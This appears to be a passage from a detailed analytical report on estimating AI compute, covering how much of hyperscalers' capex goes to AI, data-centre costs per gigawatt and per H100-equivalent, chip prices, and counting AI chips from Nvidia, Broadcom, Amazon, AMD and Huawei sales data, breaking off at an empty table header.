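The floor is an estimate and could be somewhat too high. Nvidia often records a sale when it delivers chips to a server manufacturer, before the hyperscaler receives the finished servers. When sales are rising quickly, this lag leads to an overestimate of the hyperscaler's Nvidia spending in a given quarter.

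The ratio is less useful after 2024 because Epoch began using capex to adjust its estimates of Nvidia purchases. If Epoch had kept Meta's share of Nvidia's revenue at 11%, the ratio would have fallen in 2025. Epoch thought this unlikely because Meta's AI spending seemed to be growing so fast, so it raised the share to about 13%. That may well be right, but the resulting ratio is not independent evidence that AI took a growing share of Meta's capex. Epoch also sketched a model that estimates Nvidia purchases from capex. It put the 2025 shares of Nvidia's revenue at 11% for Meta and 18% for Microsoft, compared with the 13% and 21% that Epoch adopted. The two approaches differ by about 15%, which is fairly good agreement for such indirect estimates.

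For other hyperscalers, the ratio could mislead. Google spent roughly $12–13 billion on its own TPU chips in 2025, and several times that on all TPU-related capex, none of which appears in Nvidia's revenue. Amazon also makes its own AI chips. Oracle leases its data centres and says the vast majority of its capex goes on equipment, so its ratio would be higher than that of a company that builds its own data centres, even if both devoted the same share of capacity to AI.

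### The shares that analysts use

Chalfin and Pugh estimated in November 2025 that about 75% of the five companies' 2026 capex, roughly $450 billion of $602 billion, would go to AI infrastructure. The remaining $150 billion would go to traditional cloud services and other businesses. They later raised the total to about $750 billion. If all of the increase is for AI, AI's share rises to 80%.

AI Frontier, an unsigned tracker of AI spending, gives the share of each company's spending that goes to AI. It bases these shares on stock analysts' commentary and on data-centre tracking by the research firm SemiAnalysis, and describes the method as its own. Across all the companies, AI accounts for $558 billion out of about $687 billion by its figures, or 81%.

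| Company | AI share of 2026 capex | What the companies' figures and statements suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 60% | AWS, including ordinary cloud, took 68% of additions in 2025 |
| Alphabet | 85% | No breakdown, and the spending also serves Search and YouTube |
| Microsoft | 90% | Replacement may have taken up to about 16% of additions in late 2025 |
| Meta | 95% | No breakdown, and the share presumably includes AI that chooses posts and adverts, not just frontier models |
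| Oracle | 95% | Mostly equipment, but non-AI cloud services are also growing |

AI Frontier's estimate that AI accounts for 60% of Amazon's capital spending is plausible, but its explanation of the other 40% is not. It attributes that 40% to retail and logistics, which would be $80 billion of the $200 billion that Amazon forecast in February. Spending on everything outside AWS was only about $46 billion in 2025. The 60% estimate makes more sense if part of the remainder is ordinary cloud spending.

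The AI shares for the other four companies look somewhat high. Subtracting $80 billion for Amazon from AI Frontier's $129 billion of non-AI spending leaves only about $50 billion for the other four. Platformonomics' growth rates and Epoch's figure for Oracle imply that those four spent about $109 billion in total in 2023. Some of that was already for AI, but unless it was more than half, their non-AI spending has fallen since. Keeping old servers longer or postponing other projects could explain a fall, but Microsoft's spending on replacements and Oracle's remarks about growth in its other services make one less likely. If non-AI spending at the four companies were $75 billion instead, the overall AI share would be about 77%, close to Chalfin and Pugh's original estimate.

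### Effects on the level and on growth

Counting all capex as AI spending makes the level of AI spending too high. Less obviously, it usually makes the growth rate too low.

Suppose a company spent A on AI last year and N on everything else, and that the two grow at different rates. The increase in total spending is A times the growth rate of AI spending plus N times the growth rate of the rest. Dividing by last year's total, A + N, gives

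total growth = s × AI growth + (1 − s) × non-AI growth

where s is last year's AI share, A ÷ (A + N). Rearranging gives the quantity an estimator wants:

AI growth = (total growth − (1 − s) × non-AI growth) ÷ s

If total capex rises 70% and non-AI spending rises 10%, the implied growth in AI spending depends heavily on s, the initial AI share of capex. If capex starts at $100 billion and s is 70%, non-AI spending rises from $30 billion to $33 billion and the total rises to $170 billion. AI spending must therefore have risen from $70 billion to $137 billion, or 96%. If s is 90%, the same totals imply AI spending growth of only 77%.

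| | s = 70% | s = 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in AI spending | 96% | 77% |
| AI share a year later | 81% | 94% |
| Overstatement of last year's AI spending if all capex counts as AI | 43% | 11% |
| Overstatement of this year's AI spending | 24% | 7% |

Treating all capital spending as AI spending overstates the level of AI spending. The overstatement shrinks as AI takes up more of the total, so AI spending appears to grow more slowly than it does. Applying the same AI share to every year corrects the level but not the growth rate, because multiplying every year's total by the same number leaves the ratios between years unchanged.

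The result also depends on the assumed 10% growth in non-AI spending, which we can test with Amazon's accounts by using AWS as a proxy for AI. Amazon's total additions grew 66% in 2025, and AWS accounted for 62% of them the year before. If additions outside AWS had grown 10%, AWS's additions would have had to grow 100% to produce that total. They grew 81%, because additions outside AWS grew 41%. If non-AI spending grows as fast as the total, AI spending must also grow at that rate, whatever the value of s.

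Chalfin and Pugh's projection for 2026 implies total capex growth of about 67%. If non-AI spending grows 10%, AI spending grows 81% if its 2025 share was 80%, or 110% if its share was 57%, the estimate from subtracting a 10% trend. AI spending in dollars is probably growing faster than headline capex, perhaps close to doubling in a year, although some of that growth reflects higher component prices.

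### Spending that is hard to classify

These calculations treat every purchase as either AI or non-AI spending, which has become harder to defend as the use of AI agents grows. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, and much of the work happens outside the AI chip. PCQuest's *As AI agents multiply, AMD's Zen 6 EPYC processors* describes agents retrieving information, running code, using databases and coordinating several tasks at once, all of which need CPUs and memory.

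Chip companies have reported a surge in demand for CPUs during 2026. In June, *Demand for data center CPUs has surged, and AI agents are responsible* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) attributed the surge to AI agents. AMD's chief technology officer made the same argument a month later, according to *AMD's CTO on why agentic AI needs more CPUs* (Constantin, 2026). AMD has an interest in making this claim because it sells CPUs, but recent sales are consistent with it. *AMD Passes Silicon Market Stress Test, Nearly Doubles Data Center Sales* (The Daily Upside) reports that Intel's data-centre and AI revenue rose 78% in the third quarter, and that its chief executive said it could supply only about half of what customers wanted. AMD's data-centre revenue rose 97% to $8.5 billion, although that includes its AI chips. *Intel is diverting chip making capacity to meet AI demand* (Business Today) reports that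 Intel has moved some manufacturing capacity from PC chips to server processors.

Whether to count these processors as AI spending depends on the purpose of the estimate. An investor who wants to know how much spending would disappear if demand for AI collapsed should include them. Someone estimating training compute should include them in both AI spending and the cost per H100e, or in neither. If CPU servers for agents make up 10% of AI spending but the cost figure excludes them, the chip count will be 11% too high. It is usually simpler to leave out separate CPU servers and include only the CPUs built into AI servers.

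Spending on data-centre CPUs was still fairly small in 2025. Business Today quotes a forecast by the research firm Counterpoint that data-centre CPU revenue will grow about sevenfold between 2025 and 2031, to $235 billion. That implies about $34 billion in 2025, or around 7% of the five hyperscalers' capex even if they had bought every processor. Memory, storage and other server parts would add to this. The forecast also implies growth of about 38% a year, so ordinary servers may no longer be the slow-growing part of capex that trend subtraction assumes.

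Buildings raise a different problem because they can outlast several generations of equipment. BTW Media reports that Microsoft added 88 data centres in the year to June 2026, but notes that this count does not show whether all of them serve AI. Microsoft's managers also said they could stagger when buildings are fitted out and slow purchases of CPUs and GPUs if demand changed. A building finished this year might therefore hold AI servers, ordinary servers or, for a while, nothing.

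An estimator could divide a building's cost according to how much power AI and other equipment use in it, but hyperscalers don't generally publish those figures. Dividing building costs in the same proportion as equipment is a reasonable fallback. The uncertainty can be large for a company that builds a lot. If buildings make up 39% of its additions, as they did of Microsoft's asset growth in late 2025, changing the AI portion of those buildings from 60% to 100% raises the company's overall AI share by about 16 percentage points.

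S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026) reports that Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft all say customers running AI workloads use more of their core cloud services. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said on the company's October earnings call that companies move their data and applications to AWS, use AI models on them, and then need more ordinary computing, storage and networking (鲍, 2026, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*). Jassy has a commercial reason to describe AWS's services as reinforcing one another, but his account is plausible. Spending on these ordinary services buys no AI chips, so a nowcast of training compute should exclude it even if AI is the reason for it.

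### How much the correction matters in 2026

For the five companies together, subtracting non-AI spending is now a moderate correction. Raising the assumed AI share for 2026 from 75% to 85% increases the estimated number of chips bought by 13%, about half the effect that a one-quarter change in the deployment lag had on the operational stock at the end of 2025. The correction should keep shrinking as long as AI spending grows faster than the rest. Chalfin and Pugh put non-AI spending in 2026 at $150 billion, close to the five companies' total spending in 2023. An error of a third in that figure would change the AI share by less than seven percentage points.

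Amazon needs separate treatment because it is the largest spender of the five and 鲍 reports only that most of its $220 billion capex for 2026 is for AWS. AWS's share is 79% if spending outside AWS stays at about $46 billion, and 71% if that spending grows by another 41%. Both shares include ordinary cloud services as well as AI. At AI Frontier's 60% AI share, counting all of Amazon's capex as AI would overstate its AI spending by two-thirds, or $88 billion. Ranking companies by capex would therefore exaggerate Amazon's lead in AI spending, particularly over Meta, which has no warehouses and no comparable cloud business.

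The correction matters most in comparisons with years before 2023. The five hyperscalers spent about $155 billion in 2022, so the projected $750 billion for 2026 is nearly a fivefold increase. If the AI share rose from 40% to 80%, AI spending grew almost tenfold, and if the share started at 20%, AI spending grew about nineteenfold. None of the four methods gives a good estimate for 2022, because Microsoft's quarterly asset data start in 2025, the Nvidia ratio is only a floor, and trend subtraction assumes that AI spending before the boom was negligible.

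## How much computing power a dollar of AI spending buys

The number of H100e a company bought is its AI spending divided by the full cost of one H100e, including the building and power supply. In late 2026, $100 billion of AI capex buys between 2.6 and 5.7 million H100e, depending mainly on the chip generation.

### The cost of a gigawatt

Analysts usually quote the cost of an AI data centre per gigawatt of power. The stock research firm Bernstein puts it at $39.5 billion for Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest system, according to 财联社's *伯恩斯坦拆解AI基建成本* (2026). Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, an academic study, estimates $41 billion with the previous system, GB300. Bloomberg Intelligence's figure for a site in Abilene, Texas, is only $30.7 billion, as reported in IT之家's *彭博行业研究分析AI数据中心成本* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave a round $50 billion in October,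 according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia GTC Berlin Keynote*. All four figures include the chips (in billions of dollars per gigawatt):

| Estimate | System | Computing equipment | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Intelligence | Not stated | 17.1 | 13.6 | 30.7 |
| Bernstein | Vera Rubin | 26.8 | 12.7 | 39.5 |
| Van Nieuwerburgh | GB300 | 28 | 13 | 41 |
| Huang | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 50 |

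The first three estimates give nearly the same cost for the building, power and cooling. Bloomberg Intelligence's figure for computing equipment is about $10 billion lower than the other two. Bloomberg may assume cheaper chips or fewer of them per gigawatt.

Published costs per gigawatt differ partly because some use server power and others use total facility power, which includes cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion is computing hardware. For the same research, Epoch AI (2025) quotes $29 billion per gigawatt of total facility power. Applying the $44 billion figure to a site's total power would overstate its cost by about half. Bernstein and Van Nieuwerburgh both use total facility power.

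Older estimates tend to be lower. S&P Global's estimate, as of September 2025, is $25–30 billion for a data centre that mainly runs models rather than training them, excluding custom AI chips. Costs can also depend on the type of owner. In the consultancy paper *Building AI data centres at half the cost*, Loizeau (2026) says neoclouds build AI data centres for roughly half the capital cost per megawatt of conventional cloud sites. If that saving applies to everything except the computing equipment, it would cut Bernstein's total by about 16%.

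### Where the money goes

Bernstein's estimate is the most detailed. A Vera Rubin rack, which holds 72 GPUs, draws about 220 kilowatts, and Bernstein assumes that the racks receive 78% of the site's power. A gigawatt therefore supports about 3,557 racks. Multiplying Bernstein's parts list for one rack by 3,557, then adding the costs outside the racks, gives this breakdown:

| Part | $ billion per gigawatt | Share |
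|---|---|---|
| GPUs, without their memory | 14.1 | 36% |
| High-bandwidth memory attached to the GPUs | 2.5 | 6% |
| Other memory and storage | 3.9 | 10% |
| Networking | 4.2 | 11% |
| CPUs and other rack parts | 2.1 | 5% |
| Land and building | 4.5 | 11% |
| Power supply | 3.2 | 8% |
| Cooling outside the racks | 1.8 | 5% |
| Other mechanical and electrical equipment | 3.2 | 8% |

The GPUs and their attached memory cost $16.6 billion, or about 42 cents of each dollar spent. Computing equipment as a whole costs about twice as much as everything else, and Van Nieuwerburgh's and Epoch's figures give a similar ratio. Goldman Sachs puts the ratio higher, with computing equipment costing three to four times as much as the physical data centre (Kshirsagar, 2026, *Does the Current AI Buildout Depend on an Automation Agenda?*).

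Individual sites will differ from these averages. Epoch AI modelled a gigawatt site that takes all its power from the grid, and notes that on-site generators would probably raise the cost. Electricity is a running expense, so it isn't counted in capex. It is also fairly small. Bernstein estimates it at about $1.3 billion a year per gigawatt, even at a high price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

### Chip, server and rack prices

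AI chips need other hardware to be useful, so the price per GPU rises from chip to server to rack. A server adds CPUs, memory, a chassis and power equipment, and a rack such as the GB200 NVL72 also contains the fast links that let 72 GPUs work together. Epoch AI cites a 2023 SemiAnalysis estimate that the eight GPUs in an H100 server cost $24,000 each, while the complete server cost about $34,000 per GPU.

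Epoch's own price ranges instead estimate Nvidia's computing revenue per GPU shipped. They exclude most networking, which Nvidia reports separately, and allow for server parts that other companies supply. They are suitable for estimating the number of GPUs from Nvidia's revenue, but too low for estimating it from a hyperscaler's capex.

| Chip | Price per chip | H100e per chip | Chip price per H100e | Server or rack price per chip |
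|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200, 2023 | $27,000–35,000 | 1 | $27,000–35,000 | about $34,000 |
| H100 and H200, 2025 | $22,000–30,000 | 1 | $22,000–30,000 | about $24,000 |
| GB200 | $33,000–42,000 | 2.53 | $13,000–17,000 | $36,000–57,000 |
| GB300 | $38,000–49,000 | about 2.5 | $15,000–19,000 | $42,000–56,000 |
| Rubin | about $65,000 | about 8.9 | about $7,000 | $104,000–108,000 |

The best direct evidence on price is for the H100. In late 2025 Huang said Nvidia had sold 4 million H100s and H200s outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch estimated the revenue from those chips at $126 billion, which would make the average closer to $30,000, so Epoch kept a wide price range. The low server price for 2025 is SemiAnalysis's figure for hyperscalers. It falls inside Epoch's range for the chip alone, so these sources are only loosely consistent.

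The GB200 costs roughly $13,000–17,000 per H100e ($33,000–42,000 divided by 2.53), excluding the rest of the data centre. Estimates for the full rack vary more, with HSBC at $2.6 million, SemiAnalysis at $3.2–3.5 million and Bernstein, the most recent, at $4.13 million.

The GB300 costs perhaps 10–20% more than the GB200 but has about the same peak 8-bit speed. Much of the extra money buys about 100 gigabytes more memory per GPU, which H100e does not measure. A company that switched from GB200s to GB300s would therefore appear to get less computing power per dollar, even though the newer chip is better for many uses.

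Nvidia now lists Vera Rubin as available, and racks were running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle and Nebius by July, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Rises Premarket*. Bernstein estimates that each Rubin GPU costs $55,000, plus nearly $10,000 for its memory. R&D World's *Nvidia unveils Vera Rubin architecture at CES* (2026) puts Rubin's training speed at 3.5 times that of Blackwell, the generation that includes the GB200 and GB300. Bernstein's 8-bit figures for the two racks, in a June report covered by 财联社, have the same ratio. Multiplying Blackwell's 2.53 H100e per GPU by 3.5 gives about 8.9 H100e per Rubin GPU.

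### Discounts for large buyers

Hyperscalers buy so many chips that they can negotiate lower prices. Epoch AI, citing SemiAnalysis, says they pay 5–10% less than neoclouds for Nvidia servers. Dividing a hyperscaler's spending by the industry's average price therefore undercounts its chips. The error is smaller than the discount because the average already includes hyperscalers' discounted purchases.

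Let p be the full price, d the discount and h the fraction of all chips that the large buyers purchase. They pay p(1 − d) per chip and everyone else pays p, so

average price = h × p(1 − d) + (1 − h) × p = p(1 − hd)

Dividing the average price by the large buyers' price gives the number of chips they actually get for each chip that the average price implies:

adjustment = p(1 − hd) ÷ p(1 − d) = (1 − hd) ÷ (1 − d)

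If h is 50%, a 5% discount gives 0.975 ÷ 0.95, or 1.026, and a 10% discount gives 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or 1.056. Hyperscalers therefore get about 3–6% more chips per dollar. The 50% is a share of revenue, taken from Nvidia's statements, whereas h is a share of chips, but this difference changes the result by less than half a percentage point.

The discount applies to servers, not to land or electrical transformers. Computing equipment is about two-thirds of the total cost, so the discount increases the computing power bought per dollar of AI capex by only about 2–4%. No correction is needed if the starting price is already one that hyperscalers pay.

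### Google's and Amazon's own chips

A company that designs its own chips avoids paying much of Nvidia's profit margin. Google buys its TPUs from Broadcom, which helps design them and arranges their manufacture. Epoch estimates that a TPUv7 costs Broadcom about $5,000 to produce. A chip's price is its production cost divided by one minus the seller's gross margin, so at a 60% margin, Epoch's central estimate for Broadcom, the TPUv7 would sell for $12,500. At the 75% margin that Epoch uses for Nvidia's GPUs, it would sell for $20,000.

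Epoch's median price for the TPUv7 is $12,000, or about $5,200 per H100e. Amazon's Trainium2 seems similarly cheap, at about $6,000 per H100e. SemiAnalysis estimates that each chip costs Amazon about $4,000, and it takes about 1.5 of them to match one H100. Amazon's subsidiary Annapurna Labs designs its chips, and its outside design partners reportedly earn much less from Trainium than Broadcom does from TPUs.

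These savings look smaller once the chips are in a data centre. A TPUv7 system costs about 36% as much as a Vera Rubin rack in Bernstein's model but also draws much less power, so a gigawatt site needs 9,783 of them. The total comes to $39.0 billion, almost the same as for Rubin. What differs is how much computing power the gigawatt contains:

| System | Cost per gigawatt | Million H100e per gigawatt | Cost per H100e |
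|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 (Van Nieuwerburgh) | $41 billion | 1.07 | $38,000 |
| GB200 (Bernstein) | $36.5 billion | 1.08 | $34,000 |
| TPUv7 (Bernstein) | $39.0 billion | 1.44 | $27,000 |
| Vera Rubin (Bernstein) | $39.5 billion | 2.27 | $17,000 |

The number of racks in the GB200 row comes from an earlier Bernstein estimate. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports a cost of $35 billion per gigawatt and $5.9 million per rack, including the rack's share of the building. These figures imply about 5,900 racks per gigawatt.

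The table may overstate the TPU's cost. Bernstein puts the chip at about $22,000 before memory and $26,000 with it, more than twice Epoch's estimate, but warns that its figures for custom chips are uncertain because Google discloses less than Nvidia. Two other reports give prices close to Epoch's, at $12,000 and $13,000. Using Epoch's price lowers the cost in the table from $27,000 to about $21,000 per H100e. Converting Google's TPU spending at the GB200's cost would therefore undercount the computing power it buys by 20% to 40%, while using Rubin's cost would overcount it.

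### Why computing power grows faster than spending

Newer chips usually do more arithmetic per dollar, so two growth rates multiply:

growth factor of compute bought = growth factor of AI spending × growth factor of compute per dollar

Epoch's study of 500 AI supercomputers, described in ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?*, found that the performance of leading systems grew by a factor of 2.5 a year while their hardware cost grew by a factor of 1.9, so performance per dollar improved by about 32% a year. Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI's Updated Data Centers Database* reports a later Epoch figure of 37% for AI chips. If performance per dollar improves by 37% in a year and AI spending rises by 81% (the lower of the growth rates calculated earlier for 2026), that spending buys about 2.5 times as much compute as the year before.

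A smooth trend can be badly wrong for a particular quarter, though. GB300 delivers no more 8-bit operations per dollar than GB200, while Rubin costs roughly half as much per H100e as GB200. Bernstein expects Rubin to account for 8.3 of the 35.5 gigawatts of AI equipment that manufacturers ship in 2026, and 12.1 of 43.3 in 2027. When estimating a company's compute, knowing how many Rubin racks it has received can therefore matter more than knowing its capex to the nearest few billion dollars.

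### Higher memory prices in 2026

Price increases raise capex without adding compute, so each dollar buys less. In April 2026, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Microsoft's Amy Hood both named memory prices as a central reason for rising AI spending, according to Exame's *Novo sistema de IA da Nvidia terá custo recorde por rack* (2026).

Microsoft's $190 billion April forecast included $25 billion for higher component prices, which is the clearest measure of the effect. The same purchases would otherwise have cost $165 billion, so higher prices added about 15%. If the other hyperscalers faced a similar increase, roughly $100 billion of the $750 billion that Chalfin and Pugh projected for the five companies in 2026 would cover higher prices. This extrapolation is rough because companies with long-term supply contracts may have paid less.

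The estimated cost of memory in each rack has also risen sharply, though part of the increase reflects more memory per rack rather than higher prices. Morgan Stanley put memory at $2.0 million of a $7.8 million Vera Rubin rack, 435% more than in a GB300 rack, according to PC Gamer's *A single Nvidia Vera Rubin rack is estimated to cost $7,803,148*. Memory's share of the rack's cost rose from 9% in Blackwell racks to 26%, Mujtaba reports in *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge*.

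Bernstein's June report separates price from quantity more clearly. It put memory and storage at $3.2 million per Rubin rack, compared with about $2.0 million at earlier prices. That increase adds $4.3 billion per gigawatt, or 9% of the $47 billion total that Bernstein then expected. In October, Bernstein cut its estimate for the rack from $9.1 million to $7.52 million, partly because it lowered its price forecast for high-bandwidth memory from $48 to $30.60 per gigabyte. But it also assumed less storage in the rack and stopped counting storage outside it, so prices explain only part of the cut.

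Comparing the same system at two dates avoids the effect of design changes. Bernstein's estimate of the cost of a GB200 rack rose 21%, from $3.4 million in late 2025 to $4.13 million in October 2026, although the newer figure may include more networking. Its estimate for a one-gigawatt GB200 data centre rose only 4%, from $35 billion to $36.5 billion, because Bernstein now assumes cheaper buildings and power equipment.

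Cost figures from late 2026 already include the higher prices, so they need no separate correction for inflation. If Microsoft's experience is typical, dividing 2026 spending by a 2025 cost would overstate the number of chips of any given type by about 15%.

### What $100 billion buys

The low case assumes that a company spends everything on GB300 systems at Van Nieuwerburgh's cost estimate, and the high case assumes that it spends everything on Vera Rubin systems at Bernstein's. In the middle case, Rubin makes up 23% of the power capacity bought, which is the share of 2026 shipments that Bernstein expects it to have, and the rest has the GB200's cost and speed.

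| Case | Cost per H100e | H100e from $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $38,000 | 2.6 million |
| Middle | $27,000 | 3.7 million |
| High | $17,000 | 5.7 million |

The middle case is an average for the year, but Rubin only began shipping in the second half, so its share of purchases since July must be higher than that average. If total shipments were spread evenly over the year, Rubin's share in the second half would be about 47%, and $100 billion would buy about 4.3 million H100e.

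Real sites may hold fewer chips than these calculations assume. Epoch estimates that the Abilene site had 864 H100e per megawatt of IT power in March 2026, about 30% fewer than its estimate of GB200 power use would allow. Spreading the building's cost over 30% fewer chips would raise the GB200's cost from $34,000 to about $39,000 per H100e, close to the low case. At Huang's $50 billion per gigawatt, Rubin would cost about $22,000 per H100e, and the high case would fall to 4.5 million H100e.

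The high case is more than twice the low one, while raising the AI share of capex from 75% to 85% increases the chip count by only 13%. So for 2026, uncertainty about which chips companies bought probably matters more than uncertainty about how much they spent on warehouses and ordinary cloud services.

Using the chip price alone would cause an even larger error. Dividing $100 billion by the GB200's price of $13,000–17,000 per H100e gives roughly 6–8 million H100e, but a complete GB200 data centre costing $100 billion would contain about 3 million.

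The cost per H100e also has to match what a company's capex pays for. Oracle leases its buildings, so it is better to divide its capex by the cost of the rack. For Vera Rubin, that is about $12,000 per H100e instead of $17,000, so the same capex buys nearly 50% more chips. For a company that is putting up buildings for next year's chips, dividing capex by cost overestimates computing power, because much of its current spending hasn't bought any yet.

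## Counting AI chips from the sellers' revenue

Starting from the chip sellers' accounts avoids most of the work of separating AI spending from other spending. Nvidia reports revenue from data-centre computing products separately from networking equipment, gaming chips and chips for cars. This "compute" revenue was $102.3 billion in the financial year ending in January 2025. Only about $2 billion of it came from software and cloud services, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip-sales data, and nearly all the rest came from AI hardware.

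### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

Epoch repeats one calculation for each generation of Nvidia chip in each quarter:

chips sold = compute revenue × hardware share × generation's share ÷ average price

H100e sold = chips sold × speed of one chip relative to an H100

Epoch sets the hardware share at 95–99% to exclude software and cloud revenue. It takes each generation's share mainly from remarks on Nvidia's earnings calls, because the company doesn't consistently report it. Nvidia said Blackwell made up nearly 70% of compute revenue in the quarter to April 2025. Most of the earlier revenue came from the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, the H200 (a version with more memory) and slower versions for China. Prices come from press and analyst reports.

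Nvidia earned $11 billion in revenue from Blackwell in the quarter that ended on 26 January 2025. Subtracting 3% for software leaves about $10.7 billion. At $37,000 a chip, near the middle of Epoch AI's price range for the GB200, that implies sales of about 290,000 chips, equivalent to about 730,000 H100s. Nvidia's quarters end about a month after calendar quarters, so Epoch assumes sales were spread evenly over each quarter and reassigns them to calendar quarters. About 71% of this quarter fell in 2024, which gives about 205,000 Blackwells for October to December, compared with 201,000 in the January 2026 version of Epoch's data.

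Converting to H100e greatly changes each chip's share of the total. In those three months, Nvidia also sold an estimated 325,000 H20s, a much slower chip for the Chinese market. They amounted to only 49,000 H100e, while the 201,000 Blackwells amounted to about 510,000.

Errors in dividing revenue between chip generations distort the estimate most, because newer chips give more computing power per dollar. At Epoch's 2025 prices, $1 billion of revenue represents about 39,000 H100e if it came from Hoppers and about 68,000 if it came from GB200s. When Nvidia sells both in the same quarter, the total can therefore change noticeably depending on how a vague remark on an earnings call is interpreted.

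Epoch estimates the uncertainty with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with prices and shares drawn at random from their assumed ranges. It reports the median and the range that contains 90% of the results. For Hoppers sold in the last quarter of 2024, the median is 681,000 and the range is 580,000 to 797,000. Most of Epoch's ranges for other chips are wider, extending to within a factor of about 1.5 of the median in either direction. The ranges include only the uncertainty that Epoch specified, so they don't account for errors in assumptions shared by every run.

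### The check against Nvidia's own count

In October 2025, Jensen Huang said how many Hopper and Blackwell chips Nvidia had shipped outside China. He put Blackwell at 6 million, but he counted the two pieces of silicon inside each chip separately, so the comparable number is 3 million.

| | Epoch's estimate | Nvidia's figure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100 and H200) | 4.3 million | 4 million | +8% |
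| Blackwell | 2.54 million | 3 million | −15% |
| Both, in H100e | 10.73 million | 11.59 million | −7% |

The last row counts each Blackwell as 2.53 H100e. The two errors partly cancel, and a 7% shortfall is small compared with the uncertainties in the capex method.

The Hopper result isn't a fair test, though, and is less informative than the Blackwell comparison, because Epoch had already seen Nvidia's number. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, Epoch fixed a bug in January 2026 that had made its model use higher prices than intended. The corrected model estimated more Hoppers than Nvidia had disclosed, so Epoch raised its price assumptions, which brought the total almost back to where it had been.

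Rounding can't explain the missing Blackwells, since 2.54 million chips would contain about 5 million pieces of silicon, and Huang said 6 million. Epoch may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper and too little to Blackwell, but the 300,000 surplus Hoppers are worth about $8 billion, enough to buy only around 215,000 of the missing 460,000 Blackwells. Some of the surplus may instead come from the L40, a lesser data-centre chip that Epoch ignores, so that its revenue is counted as Hopper revenue. One analyst forecast L40 sales of $2–3 billion for 2023, enough to add up to 100,000 Hoppers to the estimate.

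Price is therefore the most likely explanation for much of the gap. Epoch prices every Blackwell as part of a GB200 or GB300 system, but chips sold separately cost less, and the B100, a weaker version, costs even less. If Nvidia sold many of these, the true number of chips would be higher than Epoch's estimate, but these chips would also be somewhat slower, so the shortfall in H100e would be smaller than 7%. Epoch may also have set its Blackwell prices too high. It has not resolved the discrepancy.

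### Google's chips in Broadcom's accounts

Google doesn't disclose how many TPUs it buys, but its supplier Broadcom reports combined revenue from AI chips and networking. Broadcom's managers have said that custom chips make up roughly 65–70% of that revenue, which implies $8–8.5 billion of custom chips for 2024. Meta, the other main customer, spent about $1 billion with Broadcom that year, which it disclosed because Broadcom's chief executive sits on Meta's board. Epoch attributes the remaining $7–7.5 billion to Google.

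For 2025, Epoch puts Google's spending at about $12–13 billion, out of roughly $13 billion of custom-chip revenue. Epoch argues partly that TPU spending probably grew in line with Google's capex, so this estimate is not wholly independent of the capex method. It may also be a little high, because Epoch makes no separate deduction for ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner. Counterpoint Research reported in 2025 that ByteDance was believed to be among Broadcom's customers.

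Epoch then divides the spending by a price for each TPU, which it builds up from production costs and Broadcom's profit margin. Working out which TPUs Google bought is the difficult part. By Epoch's figures, a dollar spent on the v6e, which went into full production in late 2024, bought about three times as much computing power as a dollar spent on the older v5e. In January 2026, Epoch revised its estimates after learning from industry experts that Google's production lines switch between generations faster than Epoch had assumed. The revision raised the estimated number of TPUs by 5% and their cost by 3%, but raised their total computing power by 36%.

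TPU volumes have grown quickly since then. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Broadcom's TPU shipments for July to September 2026 at roughly 800,000 chips, or 2 million H100e, twice the computing power of the quarter before. But Broadcom's revenue is becoming harder to divide among its customers. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* reports that its AI chip revenue more than tripled in a year to $16.7 billion in the third quarter of its 2026 financial year. Broadcom has also started shipping chips for OpenAI, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*, so an estimator now has to subtract the revenue from those chips before counting TPUs.

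### Amazon's chips, from known sites and then from Amazon

No supplier's accounts reveal Amazon's purchases of Trainium chips in the way that Broadcom's reveal Google's chip purchases. Epoch first estimated the number of Trainium chips from the data centres that house them. Two large data centres that Amazon built for Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi, together held about 1 million Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, judging by satellite images and Amazon's statements. Epoch assumed that these sites had 70–85% of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips and that Anthropic had 60–90% of all Trainium2 chips. This gave a 90% interval of 1.3 to 2.7 million chips, and Epoch published an estimate of 2.5 million in January 2026.

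A month later Amazon said that 1.4 million had "landed". Epoch adopted this figure in March, cutting its estimate by 44%. In a note in its January data, Epoch had said it was "relatively confident" that the total exceeded 2 million. If the two sites held about 1 million, they made up nearly three-quarters of all Trainium2s, close to the highest share that Epoch's assumptions allowed. The known sites gave a good minimum, but Epoch had overestimated the number of chips elsewhere.

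"Landed" could mean delivered or already running, and Amazon gave the number five weeks after the year ended. Epoch suggests allowing about 10% either way for these ambiguities. Epoch has no estimate for the newer Trainium3, which became generally available in December 2025.

### AMD and Huawei

AMD's revenue also has to be split into AI and non-AI sales, because the company reports its AI chips together with its ordinary server processors. Epoch relies on AMD's statement that AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024, and on management's remarks about later quarters. It estimates that AI chips made up between 40% and 53% of AMD's data-centre revenue in the third quarter of 2025.

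Epoch has no revenue model for Huawei, so it combines analysts' counts. It estimates that Huawei made about 800,000 AI chips in 2025, equivalent to 530,000 H100s, and assumes that Huawei sold them all. Analysts disagree about the mix of chip models, and the US Commerce Department's figure was 200,000 chips, possibly because it covered only those made entirely in China.

### Which estimates deserve most trust

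The table lists the five companies roughly in order of how reliable their sales figures are up to the end of 2025. The quantities are for the last quarter of that year and come from Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*.

| Seller | H100e shipped, Q4 2025 | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
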